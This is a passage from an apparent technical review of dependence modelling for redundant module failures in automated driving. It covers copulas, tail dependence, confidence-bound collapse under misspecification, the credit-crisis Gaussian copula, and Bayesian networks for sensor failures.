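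One way to fit a Clayton copula to continuous data is to calculate Kendall's tau from the sample and set the parameter to $2\tau/(1-\tau)$. This can go badly wrong with pass/fail data, because most pairs of missions tie. Ties count as neither concordant nor discordant, which pulls tau towards zero. The two channels have a sample tau of 0.011, which gives a parameter of about 0.02 and a copula close to independence. That copula predicts between four and six joint failures in 10,000 missions, depending on whether low or high scores stand for failure, but the true number is 60. Choosing the parameter to match the overlap directly avoids this error.

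Statisticians disagree about how much these problems matter. Genest and Neslehova still defend copula models for discrete data because the models are valid joint distributions, they are convenient for simulation and robustness testing, and in the usual families a higher parameter still means stronger dependence. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) reports that several researchers see no major practical consequences in the lack of a unique copula. One of them, Nikoloulopoulos, takes this view in *A survey on multivariate copula-based models for multivariate discrete response data*, which reviews such models and suggests a general procedure for using them.

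*An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) rejects these reassurances and argues that the concept of a copula needs a more fundamental definition before it suits discrete data. *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) gives conditions under which the data determine a copula's parameters when the marginals are discrete, continuous or mixed. It criticizes much applied work for ignoring the problem or fitting continuous marginals anyway.

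The overlap of 60 determines the correlation if we assume a Gaussian copula, or the Gumbel parameter if we assume a Gumbel copula, but the data don't determine which family is right. Choosing the wrong family is harmless if the engineer only uses the model to summarize the overlap found in the tests, but it becomes a serious problem when the model is used to estimate a probability that nobody measured, which is usually why someone fitted it.

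### Dependence models for driving sensors

Research on automated driving has used copulas, though mostly for purposes other than combining module failures. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses one to link two separate distributions when estimating the risk from perception failures. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies them to the random data used in validation.

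The closest work on combining sensor failures is *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on proving that a vehicle's perception is reliable. It uses a different model with the same weakness. The paper treats the whole vehicle as a series system and adds up the failure rates of perception, planning and actuation. For perception, it assumes that the vehicle accepts an object if at least $k$ of its $n$ sensors confirm it.

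They then need the probability that several sensors err at once. Their beta-binomial model works as if each situation had its own error probability, drawn from a beta distribution and shared by all the sensors, which err independently once that probability is set. This is Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty with a particular shape. It takes two numbers, the average error probability $p$ and the correlation $\rho$ between two sensors' errors, which set the parameters of the beta distribution:

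$$\alpha = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

If three sensors each miss 2% of obstacles and each pair misses 60 in 10,000 together, then $\rho$ is 0.286, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 2.45. All three sensors miss on 27 missions in 10,000, and a car that needs two sensors to agree fails to brake on 125. The Gaussian copula gave 119. This agreement is weak evidence about real sensors, because both models assume a smoothly varying difficulty that affects every sensor in the same way. The pair data still allow anything from 60 to 180 braking failures.

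Berk and colleagues gave all sensors the same error rate and the same correlation because they were deriving targets for sensor makers rather than describing a particular car. They list the dependence between errors of different sensor types as an unsolved problem. Berk, Kroll and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), that road tests could feasibly demonstrate the reliability of a redundant set of sensors if their errors are only weakly dependent. They also point to dependence over time. A low sun or a gust of rain can blind a sensor for several seconds, so an error in one measurement cycle makes another more likely in the next.

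Collecting this data takes a lot of work because someone has to establish which objects were really there. The 2018 paper by Berk and colleagues also describes a method that estimates each sensor's error rate without a reference, by comparing redundant sensors with each other. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tried this approach on object data from Waymo. The estimates could get close to the sensors' actual reliabilities, but they weren't robust to changes in the method's parameters. Some fragility is expected because an object that every sensor misses produces no disagreement, so the model has to infer how often that happens.

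### More data can make the guarantee worse

A wrong copula gives a wrong estimate, and Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the usual kind of confidence bound doesn't allow for this error. They fit a one-factor Gaussian copula to test data, calculate the probability that all modules succeed, and use the bootstrap to get a lower confidence bound. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed missions, repeats the calculation on each, and uses a low value among the results as the bound.

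To test it, they constructed two joint distributions for three modules that each succeed 60% of the time. One is a Gaussian copula with a loading of 0.8. The other, found with the linear program, has the lowest probability of overall success of any distribution with the same marginals and pair probabilities. In both, each pair of modules succeeds together 46.5% of the time.

| Modules that succeed | Gaussian copula | Worst case with the same pairs |
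|---|---|---|
| All three | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one | 18.5% | 0% |
| None | 20.4% | 26.5% |

No method that uses only data on single modules and pairs can distinguish these two distributions. With data from either one, the fitted model converges on an overall success probability of 0.392, but the true value for the second is 0.330.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then simulated tests of various sizes, 200 times each, and counted how often the nominal 95% lower bound was at or below the true success probability:

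| Missions per test | Bound correct, data from the worst case | Bound correct, data from the Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The right-hand column shows that the bootstrap works as intended when the model is right. When the model is wrong, the bound gets worse with more data, because it allows only for sampling error. The fitted model converges on a success probability $R_F$, which exceeds the true probability $R$ by $\Delta = 0.062$. The bound is $R_F$ minus a margin, so it is correct only if the margin is at least $\Delta$. As the number of missions $n$ grows, the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while $\Delta$ stays the same. Going from 250 missions to 2,000 cuts the margin by nearly two thirds. With enough data, the whole interval lies above $R$, and the probability that the bound is correct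 tends to zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this limit as a theorem. Coverage fell at every step in the simulation, although this doesn't follow from the theorem. An earlier version of their paper reported a similar collapse with data drawn from the Gaussian copula itself, which can't happen because the model is then correct and $\Delta$ is zero. The right-hand column shows their results when they reran that experiment.

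The left-hand column is a deliberately bad case. Its true distribution has the lowest $R$ consistent with the pair data, and it has no missions with exactly one success, which no one should expect of real modules. If a model errs in the other direction, so that $R_F$ is below $R$, the bound is still valid, but too low. The experiment proves that the collapse is possible and that pair data cannot reveal it, but not that it is common.

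The size of the problem also depends on the system. For the three-module vehicle, the fitted copula gives 269 failures in 10,000 and the worst case is 270. It would take millions of missions to shrink the sampling margin below that gap. For the car with three sensors, the copula gives 119 and the worst case is 180, so roughly a thousand missions would be enough.

Running all the modules together would quickly reveal the error. In 250 missions, the Gaussian copula predicts about 46 with exactly one success, while the worst-case distribution produces none. But an engineer with complete runs could count the system's failures directly instead of modeling them. Engineers are most tempted to use the model when they can't run the whole system, which also means they can't check it.

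### Ways to use a copula more safely

The simplest precaution is to fit several families and report the range of answers. For the two channels with relaxed tolerances, this gives 20 to 290 joint failures per million missions, a much better summary than the Gaussian figure of 150 alone. The true number can still fall outside this range, because the range mostly reflects how different the few convenient families are. The overlap measured at 2% is consistent with anything from 0 to 1,000 joint failures per million at 0.1%. For the three sensors, the two models agreed closely even though the possible values differed by a factor of three.

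Bhardwaj and colleagues' software reports the fitted value as an uncertified diagnostic beside the guarantee from the linear program. If the two are far apart, measuring more joint successes, such as those of three modules at a time, may raise the guarantee. Because the copula is used only as a diagnostic, a wrong one can waste some testing effort but can't make the guarantee false.

There are also bounds that use what is known about a copula without assuming the rest. Suppose tests establish that two modules fail together with probability $d$ when their tolerances make them fail with probabilities $a$ and $b$. If new tolerances change those probabilities to $a'$ and $b'$, the new overlap $D$ satisfies

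$$\max\big(0,\; a'+b'-1,\; d - (a-a')^+ - (b-b')^+\big) \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min\big(a',\; b',\; d + (a'-a)^+ + (b'-b)^+\big),$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. These are the improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for a copula known at one point. If a copula is known at several points, each gives its own limits and the tightest apply.

The reasoning is a count of missions. The two channels start with 200 failures each in 10,000 missions, 60 of them shared. If relaxed tolerances remove 20 failures from each channel, at most 40 of the shared ones can disappear, so at least 20 remain:

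| Each channel fails on | Joint failures, marginals only | Joint failures, using the measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 to 180 | 20 to 60 |
| 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 60 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The measurement is informative only near the tolerances at which the engineers made it. At 10 failures per channel, the estimates of the overlap from the three copula families come entirely from the assumptions of each family, not from the measurement.

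Peter Tankov studied these bounds for two quantities when the copula is known on any set of points. Lux and Papapantoleon extended them to any number of quantities in *Improved Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance* (2016). Their versions can also use a measure of association, or the joint distributions of smaller groups of the quantities.

The bounds always hold, but they may be wider than necessary. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) recounts that Tankov found conditions on the known points under which the two limits are copulas, so for each limit, a single possible dependence attains it at every point. Lux and Papapantoleon showed that this almost never happens with three or more quantities. The limits are then only quasi-copulas, functions that share a copula's basic properties but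 can imply negative probabilities for some combinations of scores. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) shows that even with two quantities, if the known points violate Tankov's conditions, there may be no copula that reaches the limit at a given point.

These formulas are unnecessary for a few modules with pass-or-fail data at fixed tolerances, because the linear program already gives the tightest range. They are useful when the errors are continuous and the tolerance of interest differs slightly from the one tested.

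## Joint failures in the tail and scarce data

If two redundant modules each fail on one mission in a million, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 predicts about 4.5 joint failures per billion missions. A t copula with the same correlation predicts about 250. Few test programmes are long enough to show which prediction is right by counting joint failures, so the estimate depends on an assumption about the tail, the rare missions on which both modules perform extremely badly.

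### How much dependence survives in the tail

Suppose two modules each fail with probability $p$, and engineers keep relaxing the tolerances so that $p$ shrinks. The tail dependence coefficient is the limiting share of one module's failures on which the other fails too:

$$\lambda = \lim_{p \to 0} \frac{P(\text{both fail})}{p}.$$

The tail dependence coefficient $\lambda$ is 1 if the failures are always nested and 0 if they are independent. The Gumbel copula fitted earlier to the two perception channels has $\lambda = 0.29$, which is why it predicted 290 joint failures per million missions when each channel failed on 1,000 of them.

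For a Gaussian copula, $\lambda$ is zero whenever the correlation $\rho$ is below 1. If two standard normal scores both exceed a threshold, so does their average, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, less than 1. As the threshold rises, the probability that the average exceeds it becomes negligible compared with the probability that a single score does, so the share of failures that the modules have in common goes to zero. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) credits the first proof of this result to Sibuya in 1960.

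A t copula starts with the same two normal scores and divides both by one random number, which is different on each mission. When that number is close to zero, both scores become extreme together. The parameter $\nu$, the degrees of freedom, controls how often this happens, and a small $\nu$ makes it more common. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the formula

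$$\lambda = 2\,\bar t_{\nu+1}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $\bar t_{\nu+1}(x)$ is the probability that a t-distributed variable with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom exceeds $x$. With $\nu = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.25, so a quarter of one module's failures are shared however rare they become. Even at zero correlation, $\lambda$ is 0.08.

A coefficient of zero doesn't mean that rare failures are independent, a distinction that *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* draws carefully. The 4.5 joint failures per billion in the Gaussian example are about 4,500 times what independence predicts. Ledford and Tawn introduced a second coefficient, $\eta$, in 1996 to measure how fast the joint probability vanishes:

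$$P(\text{both fail}) = \ell(1/p)\; p^{1/\eta}.$$

The factor $\ell$ changes more slowly than any power of $p$. Independence gives $\eta = 1/2$, and a Gaussian copula gives $\eta = (1+\rho)/2$.

The coefficient $\eta$ shows how much a redundant pair gains from more reliable modules. If each module's failure probability falls tenfold and the copula stays the same, the joint probability falls by a factor of roughly $10^{1/\eta}$. The factor is 100 under independence, about 22 for a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, and only 10 if $\lambda$ is positive, because $\eta$ is then 1.

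*Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) studies Gaussian copulas whose correlation is random, as it might be if two sensors agreed more closely in some weather than in others. If the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1, there can be a borderline case where $\lambda$ is zero but $\eta$ is 1. The shared fraction of failures then vanishes as the modules improve, but so slowly that the redundant pair gains little more from better modules than it would with true tail dependence.

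### The same correlation, different rare failures

The table gives the probability that two redundant modules both fail as each one's failure probability falls from 1% to one in a million. Both t copulas have four degrees of freedom.

| Each module fails | Independent | Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | t, correlation 0.5 | t, correlation 0.13 | Fréchet upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
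| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The Gaussian and t figures come from numerical integration. Let the failure probability $s$ of each module grow from 0 to $p$ in small steps. Each step adds the missions on which one score sits exactly at the threshold and the other lies beyond it. Either module can be the one at the threshold, so

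$$P(\text{both fail}) = 2\int_0^p P(U_2 > 1-s \mid U_1 = 1-s)\,ds,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the scores' ranks between 0 and 1. The conditional probability inside the integral has a closed form for both families. As a check on the Gaussian column, *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) quotes an approximation by Ledford and Tawn that includes the constants. It is about 12% too high in the first row and 4% too high in the last.

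With a correlation of 0.5, the Gaussian and t copulas give similar joint failure probabilities when module failures are common. If each module failed on 10% of missions, the probability of both failing would be 3.2% under the Gaussian copula and 3.8% under the t copula. If each failed on one mission in a million, the joint probability would be 57 times as high under the t copula as under the Gaussian.

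The t copula with a correlation of 0.13 matches the Gaussian copula at a failure rate of 1%, so pass-or-fail tests at that rate can't distinguish them. At a failure rate of one in a million, the t copula predicts 24 times as many joint failures as the Gaussian copula.

A third redundant channel can add less protection than you would expect from looking at the channels in pairs. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) shows that three quantities with a Gaussian copula can have no tail dependence in any pair and still be dependent in the tail as a group. Suppose each channel fails when its normal score exceeds a high threshold $t$, and the scores have a correlation of 0.6 between channels 1 and 2 and 0.85 between channel 3 and each of the others. If the first two scores are both at $t$, the expected third score is 2 × 0.85 / 1.6 ≈ 1.06 times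 $t$, which is over the threshold. As failures become rarer, the third channel therefore fails on almost every mission where the first two both fail.

### When no joint failure has happened yet

If $n$ independent missions include no joint failure, the 95% upper limit on the joint probability is the value $q$ for which such a clean record has a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

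This limit is exact and assumes nothing about the copula, but it is weak. If two modules each fail once in 10,000 missions, and 100,000 missions produce no joint failure, the upper limit is 3 × 10⁻⁵. That doesn't rule out even the t copula with a correlation of 0.5, under which 100,000 missions would produce no joint failure about 8% of the time. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁸, the joint failure probability under independence, would take 300 million missions without a joint failure.

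Looking only at missions where one module failed can be more efficient. If the first module failed ten times and the second worked each time, the second fails on at most 26% of the first module's failures, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 failures of the first module, with the second working in all of them. A company with a large archive of logged failures could replay them through the second module without driving new missions. The archive has to be representative, though, and replay misses any failure that depends on how the two modules interact on the road.

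### Near misses in place of failures

A pass-or-fail record treats a position error just inside the tolerance the same as an error of zero. If the test logs the size of each error, the near misses also carry information about the tail. A simple method is to count joint exceedances at two thresholds below the one of interest and extrapolate with Ledford and Tawn's formula.

Suppose 10,000 missions follow the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the worst 5% of missions for one module and the worst 5% for the other have 121 in common. For the worst 1%, the number is 13. The joint count falls by a factor of 9.4 when the threshold probability falls by a factor of 5, so the estimate of $1/\eta$ is

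$$\frac{\log 9.4}{\log 5} \approx 1.39.$$

Extrapolating from 1% to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, very close to the true 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. If the data follow the t copula with the same correlation, the average counts are 169 and 29, and the same calculation gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. This is 30% below the true 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, but far closer than a fitted Gaussian copula would have been.

These counts are averages, and a single real test could easily produce 9 or 17 joint exceedances instead of 13. With the other count unchanged, the Gaussian estimate would then be 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 6 × 10⁻⁶, a twelvefold difference caused by sampling error in one count.

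Lowering the thresholds gives larger counts and so a smaller variance, but it adds bias by including ordinary missions, on which dependence may be quite different. Every estimator of this type has this trade-off. The simplest estimator of $\lambda$ is the share of the worst $k$ missions that the modules have in common, so the analyst has to choose $k$. *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient* (2021) derives the mean squared error as a function of the threshold, which gives a principled way to choose, though the choice still relies on a parametric copula fitted to the tail. *Reduced-bias estimation of the residual dependence index with unnamed marginals* (2021) addresses the bias in estimates of $\eta$.

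Frahm and colleagues tested several estimators on simulated data from four distributions. When the true coefficient was 0.44, most of them did well. When it was zero, all of them did badly. These are the average estimates of a coefficient that was really zero, for three of the methods:

| Method | 250 observations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted t copula | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Share of the worst $k$ in common | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
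| Estimator that assumes an extreme-value copula | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last method's standard deviation fell from 0.044 to 0.010 as the sample size increased, but its error did not shrink. At 5,000 observations, the average estimate was 34 standard deviations from the truth. The collapse in coverage described for copulas has the same cause.

They also constructed an example that resembles driving. In 70% of cases, two scores have a correlation of 0.5. In the other 30%, both scores tend to be higher and their correlation is 0.9, as might happen on difficult roads. The true $\lambda$ is zero, as it is for any finite mixture of normal distributions. But 2,000 draws looked much like draws from a Gumbel copula with $\lambda = 0.64$, and the estimates were nearly the same for every threshold.

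An estimate can also miss tail dependence that exists. When Frahm and colleagues fitted normal marginals to data with strong tail dependence and heavy-tailed marginals, the visible tail dependence almost disappeared. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* points out that smoothing the estimated copula makes $\lambda$ zero whatever the data. Frahm and colleagues advise testing for tail dependence before estimating it, and comparing several methods. For a safety case, overstating $\lambda$ for a redundant pair is less dangerous than understating it.

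Heffernan and Tawn's conditional extremes model (2004) avoids deciding in advance whether $\lambda$ is zero. It first rescales each score so that its upper tail is exponential. Then it describes the second score $Y$ on missions where the first score $X$ is large:

$$Y = aX + X^{b}\,W.$$

Here $W$ is a residual whose distribution no longer depends on $X$. Analysts estimate $a$ and $b$ from missions above a threshold, then simulate larger values of $X$ and combine them with residuals from the data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the second score grows as fast as the first and $\lambda$ is positive. A Gaussian copula with positive correlation corresponds to $a = \rho^2$ and $b = 1/2$. The model can also describe missions on which one module performs extremely badly and the other only moderately badly, which the two coefficients can't.

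All these methods assume that the pattern among near misses continues out to the failures. That is reasonable if the same mechanism causes both, such as fog that thickens gradually, but wrong if a mechanism causes failures without near misses. Suppose a power supply shared by both modules fails once in 100 million missions. Position errors logged on other missions would not reveal this risk, yet it alone would cause more than twice as many joint failures as the Gaussian copula predicts in the last row of the table. Engineers have to find such causes by examining the design and add them separately, as the beta-factor model does.

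A useful near-miss score also has to get worse in the same situations that eventually cause failures. A module whose largest position errors come from rain may fail outright because of a software crash, and the rain data are then little help in predicting the crash.

### The Gaussian copula and the credit crisis

The best-known case of a widely used dependence model that turned out badly comes from finance. In *On Default Correlation*, the statistician David X. Li (2000), who is not the Li who studied security pipelines, proposed treating each company's time until default as a random variable and joining these times with a copula. The idea came from actuarial science. According to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, David Li had taught alongside an actuary who used copulas to price annuities for married couples, whose deaths are not independent.

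The main application was the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. A bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche resembles a series system because it takes the first losses, so a single default hurts it. The most senior tranche resembles a highly redundant system because it typically loses money only after about 20% of the pool has defaulted. As with modules, higher correlation helps the lowest tranche and harms the senior one.

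David Li's framework allows any copula, but the industry settled on the Gaussian, usually with the same correlation for every pair of borrowers. Donnelly and Embrechts criticize this model for having no tail dependence, although defaults cluster in a crisis, and for omitting economic causes, such as house prices, that a bank could vary in a stress test. They also note that it is static, so it can't represent a market that changes quickly. To show that tail dependence matters at realistic sample sizes, they simulated 5,000 points from each of two copulas, a Gaussian and a Gumbel, with about the same correlation, 0.7. Both variables were more than two standard deviations above the mean at 43 points with the Gaussian copula and 70 with the Gumbel. Beyond three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5.

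Users could see that the model was wrong because traders needed a different correlation for each tranche to match market prices, when correlation should be a property of the whole pool. In May 2005, after rating agencies downgraded Ford and General Motors, the prices of different tranches moved in opposite directions and some supposedly hedged positions lost heavily. On some days, no correlation value could reproduce the prices.

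After the much larger crisis of 2007–08, *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), a magazine article subtitled "The Formula that Killed Wall Street", put much of the blame on David Li's formula. Donnelly and Embrechts call such criticism entirely unjustified. They accept that the model was too simple, but say academics and practitioners had often exposed its flaws, and that misuse of mathematics was at worst a partial cause. They are mathematicians defending their field, and Embrechts had himself warned about the Gaussian copula's tails before the crisis, but the record of warnings supports their claim that the flaws had been exposed. *WARNING* (2010) adds that Salmon's article undercuts its own headline by reporting that people had foreseen the damage.

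The second article by MacKenzie and Spears (2014), *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, draws on 114 interviews, some from before the crisis, and describes the Gaussian copula's role in the crisis more specifically. The derivatives departments of investment banks made the most sophisticated use of the model, and their losses were on the order of a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The ruinous losses came from CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch.

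Rating agencies had assessed those products with simpler Gaussian models that mostly predated David Li's version. With little data, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities of the same type, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. The marginals were wrong as well as the dependence, because the default probabilities came from years when house prices rose almost continuously.

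A formula for a large pool of identical loans, which the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek derived before David Li's work, shows how much each error can matter. The inputs here are illustrative:

| Each loan defaults with probability | Correlation | More than 20% of the pool defaults with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 15% |

Doubling the correlation makes a senior loss between three and four times as likely. Raising the default probability to 10% with the same Gaussian copula makes it about 21 times as likely. Donnelly and Embrechts think many companies would have avoided senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a t or Gumbel copula. They may be right, but a better copula with the same default probabilities would still have understated the risk. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a convenient joint model can do great harm,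 but weaker evidence that missing tail dependence caused the harm.

Of the eight modellers MacKenzie and Spears interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of those five were critical. Across all their interviews, nearly all the modellers kept using it because accountants and risk controllers accepted it, and traders' bonuses depended on that acceptance. Others deliberately exploited the rating models, using optimisation software to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn top ratings. Those tended to be the pools whose risk the models understated most. Engineers could accidentally favour designs whose risk is understated in the same way if they compared many redundant designs using one assumed correlation and built the one with the lowest predicted failure rate.

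## Bayesian networks for driving pipelines

Engineers can also use a Bayesian network to model the causes of dependence. A copula's correlation summarises how strongly two modules tend to do badly on the same missions, but it doesn't explain why. If the cause is fog, engineers can add fog to the network as a variable and record how often each module fails with and without it. They can then predict how the risk changes with the weather, but the network misses any dependence from causes they left out.

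### A network with one hard-scene node

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with a probability table for each node. The nodes are variables, such as the weather or whether perception fails. Arrows run from parents to children, usually from causes to effects, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A node's conditional probability table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution:

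$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$ stands for the states of node $i$'s parents.

Suppose one mission in ten takes place in a hard scene, such as thick fog, and arrows run from the scene to each module:

| | Hard scene (10% of missions) | Easy scene (90%) | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception fails | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Planning fails | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
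| Control fails | 2.75% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Three-module vehicle fails | 18.2% | 1.74% | 3.39% |
| Two perception channels both fail | 1.21% | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Vehicle with duplicated perception fails | 9.2% | 0.76% | 1.60% |

No arrow connects the modules directly, so they fail independently within each type of scene. The three-module vehicle's failure probability, averaged over the two types, is 0.1 × 0.182 + 0.9 × 0.0174 = 0.0339.

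Assuming independence across all missions would give 0.0347 for the vehicle and 0.0004 for the two channels. The shared scene lowers the vehicle's figure by about 2% but more than triples the figure for the channels. This is the earlier model of varying difficulty with only two levels, except that the level is observable.

Bayes' rule updates the network's probabilities given new evidence. Suppose we learn from a log that perception failed. Of the 200 perception failures in 10,000 missions, 110 happen in hard scenes, so the probability that the scene was hard rises from 10% to 55%. The probability that planning failed too rises from 1% to 3.25%. But if we already knew from a weather report that the scene was hard, the probability that planning failed would stay at 5.5% after we learned of the perception failure.

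A copula can also update planning's failure probability after a perception failure, but it has no variable for a weather report. Naming a cause also lets the makers act on it. For example, if the car does not drive in hard scenes, it misses 10% of its missions and fails on 1.74% of the rest.

### Converting a fault tree

Engineers who already have a fault tree can convert it mechanically into a Bayesian network. Each basic failure becomes a node without parents, and each gate becomes a node whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. For an AND gate, the probability of failure is 1 if all the parents fail and 0 otherwise. The network gives the same answer as the tree but is easier to extend. A shared power supply can be a single node with several children, and a node can have more than two states. Werling and colleagues consider the restriction to yes-or-no variables the main limitation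 of fault trees.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models a perception system with two redundant sensors as both a fault tree and a Bayesian network, using illustrative numbers. Object size and occlusion affect one sensor, while traffic density and object distance affect the other. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the network, dense traffic also makes occlusion more likely, so it affects both sensors. The network's gates are also imperfect, so if both sensors miss an object, the combined output still has a 5% chance of including it.

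The fault tree implies that the system would never miss an object without dense traffic, whereas the network implies that removing dense traffic would reduce misses only by a factor of 3.6.

Traffic affects both sensors' misses, but it adds little dependence between them here. The paper's tables imply a probability of 1.93 × 10⁻⁴ that both sensors miss an object, compared with 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ if their misses were independent. Going from light to dense traffic raises one sensor's miss probability from 0.3% to 2.5%, but the other's only from 1.4% to 1.6%. A common cause makes joint failures much more frequent only if it strongly affects both modules.

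Arrows that follow cause and effect can also help engineers choose a fix. In another invented example from Gansch and colleagues, a camera misses 5.5% of objects overall. Brightening the images raises the miss rate to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The camera misses only 4.8% of brightly lit objects, but this is because bright light mostly occurs in sunny weather, and the good weather helps the camera. Engineers need the right arrows for this reasoning, and they can't determine an arrow's direction from correlations alone.

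### Applications in driving

Much of the published work responds to ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system can't cope with the situation. Circumstances that expose such limits are called "triggering conditions" in the standard. In a Bayesian network, they become ancestors of the module failures.

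Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built a seven-node network for objects that a lidar system misses. Experts drew the arrows, which run from weather to road surface and illumination, and from those two to reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (when only part of an object is in view) affect whether the lidar misses the object.

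The tables came from about 20,000 labelled instances, mostly recorded on highways near Stuttgart. The researchers divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and learned separate tables for each. The lidar missed fewer objects close to the car and more that were largely hidden. Given evidence such as the weather or occlusion, the network predicted with 72% to 76% accuracy whether the lidar would miss an object. That is hard to interpret as a safety result, because a model that always predicted "detected" would be right as often as the lidar detects an object. The network also covers only one type of sensor, so it can't show how often different sensors fail together.

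In Machida (2019), three neural networks misclassified 130, 247 and 157 of 2,520 traffic-sign images, and all three were wrong on about 64. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such images would be less than one. Wen and Machida (2023) later applied Bayesian networks to systems of this kind in *Bayesian Network Reliability Modeling for Three-version Machine Learning Systems*.

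Werling and colleagues build a separate network for each hazardous scenario. In one worked example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the car's lane. The nodes include the car's speed, the other vehicle's angle and mass, the distance at which each of three sensors detects it, the collision speed and the resulting injury. The data on the scene come from fleet records, the data on sensor performance from test-track runs, and the injury risk from accident research. Within the network, a Gaussian copula links several of the scene variables.

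Werling and colleagues drew 100,000 random encounters from this network. The probability of an injury in the upper two of three severity classes was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about ten times the budget for all scenarios together. Most of the risk came from high speed, a common cause that made all three sensors detect the vehicle later and lengthened the braking distance. The team therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which brought the risk within budget.

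A Bayesian network can also supply perception errors to a simulator. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) link fog, rain and darkness to a loss of contrast and sharpness in camera images, and link that loss to missed or misplaced objects. At each time step, the simulator inserts such errors at random before the data reach the driving software.

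In one run, the simulated camera repeatedly lost sight of a stationary car in the dark, but the vehicle braked almost exactly as it did with perfect perception. In another, the camera merged two vehicles into one wide object, causing unnecessary braking. So whether a perception failure matters depends on its type and timing, which a single yes-or-no perception node leaves out. Fei and colleagues have not yet calibrated the model on real sensor data, and they report only three scenarios, so their results don't provide a system failure probability.

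The 2025 paper *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* updates a Bayesian network while vehicles drive in a platoon. It combines a classifier's output with the sensor context and a warning that the input is unlike the training data, to help distinguish between possible causes of a failure.

### Missing causes

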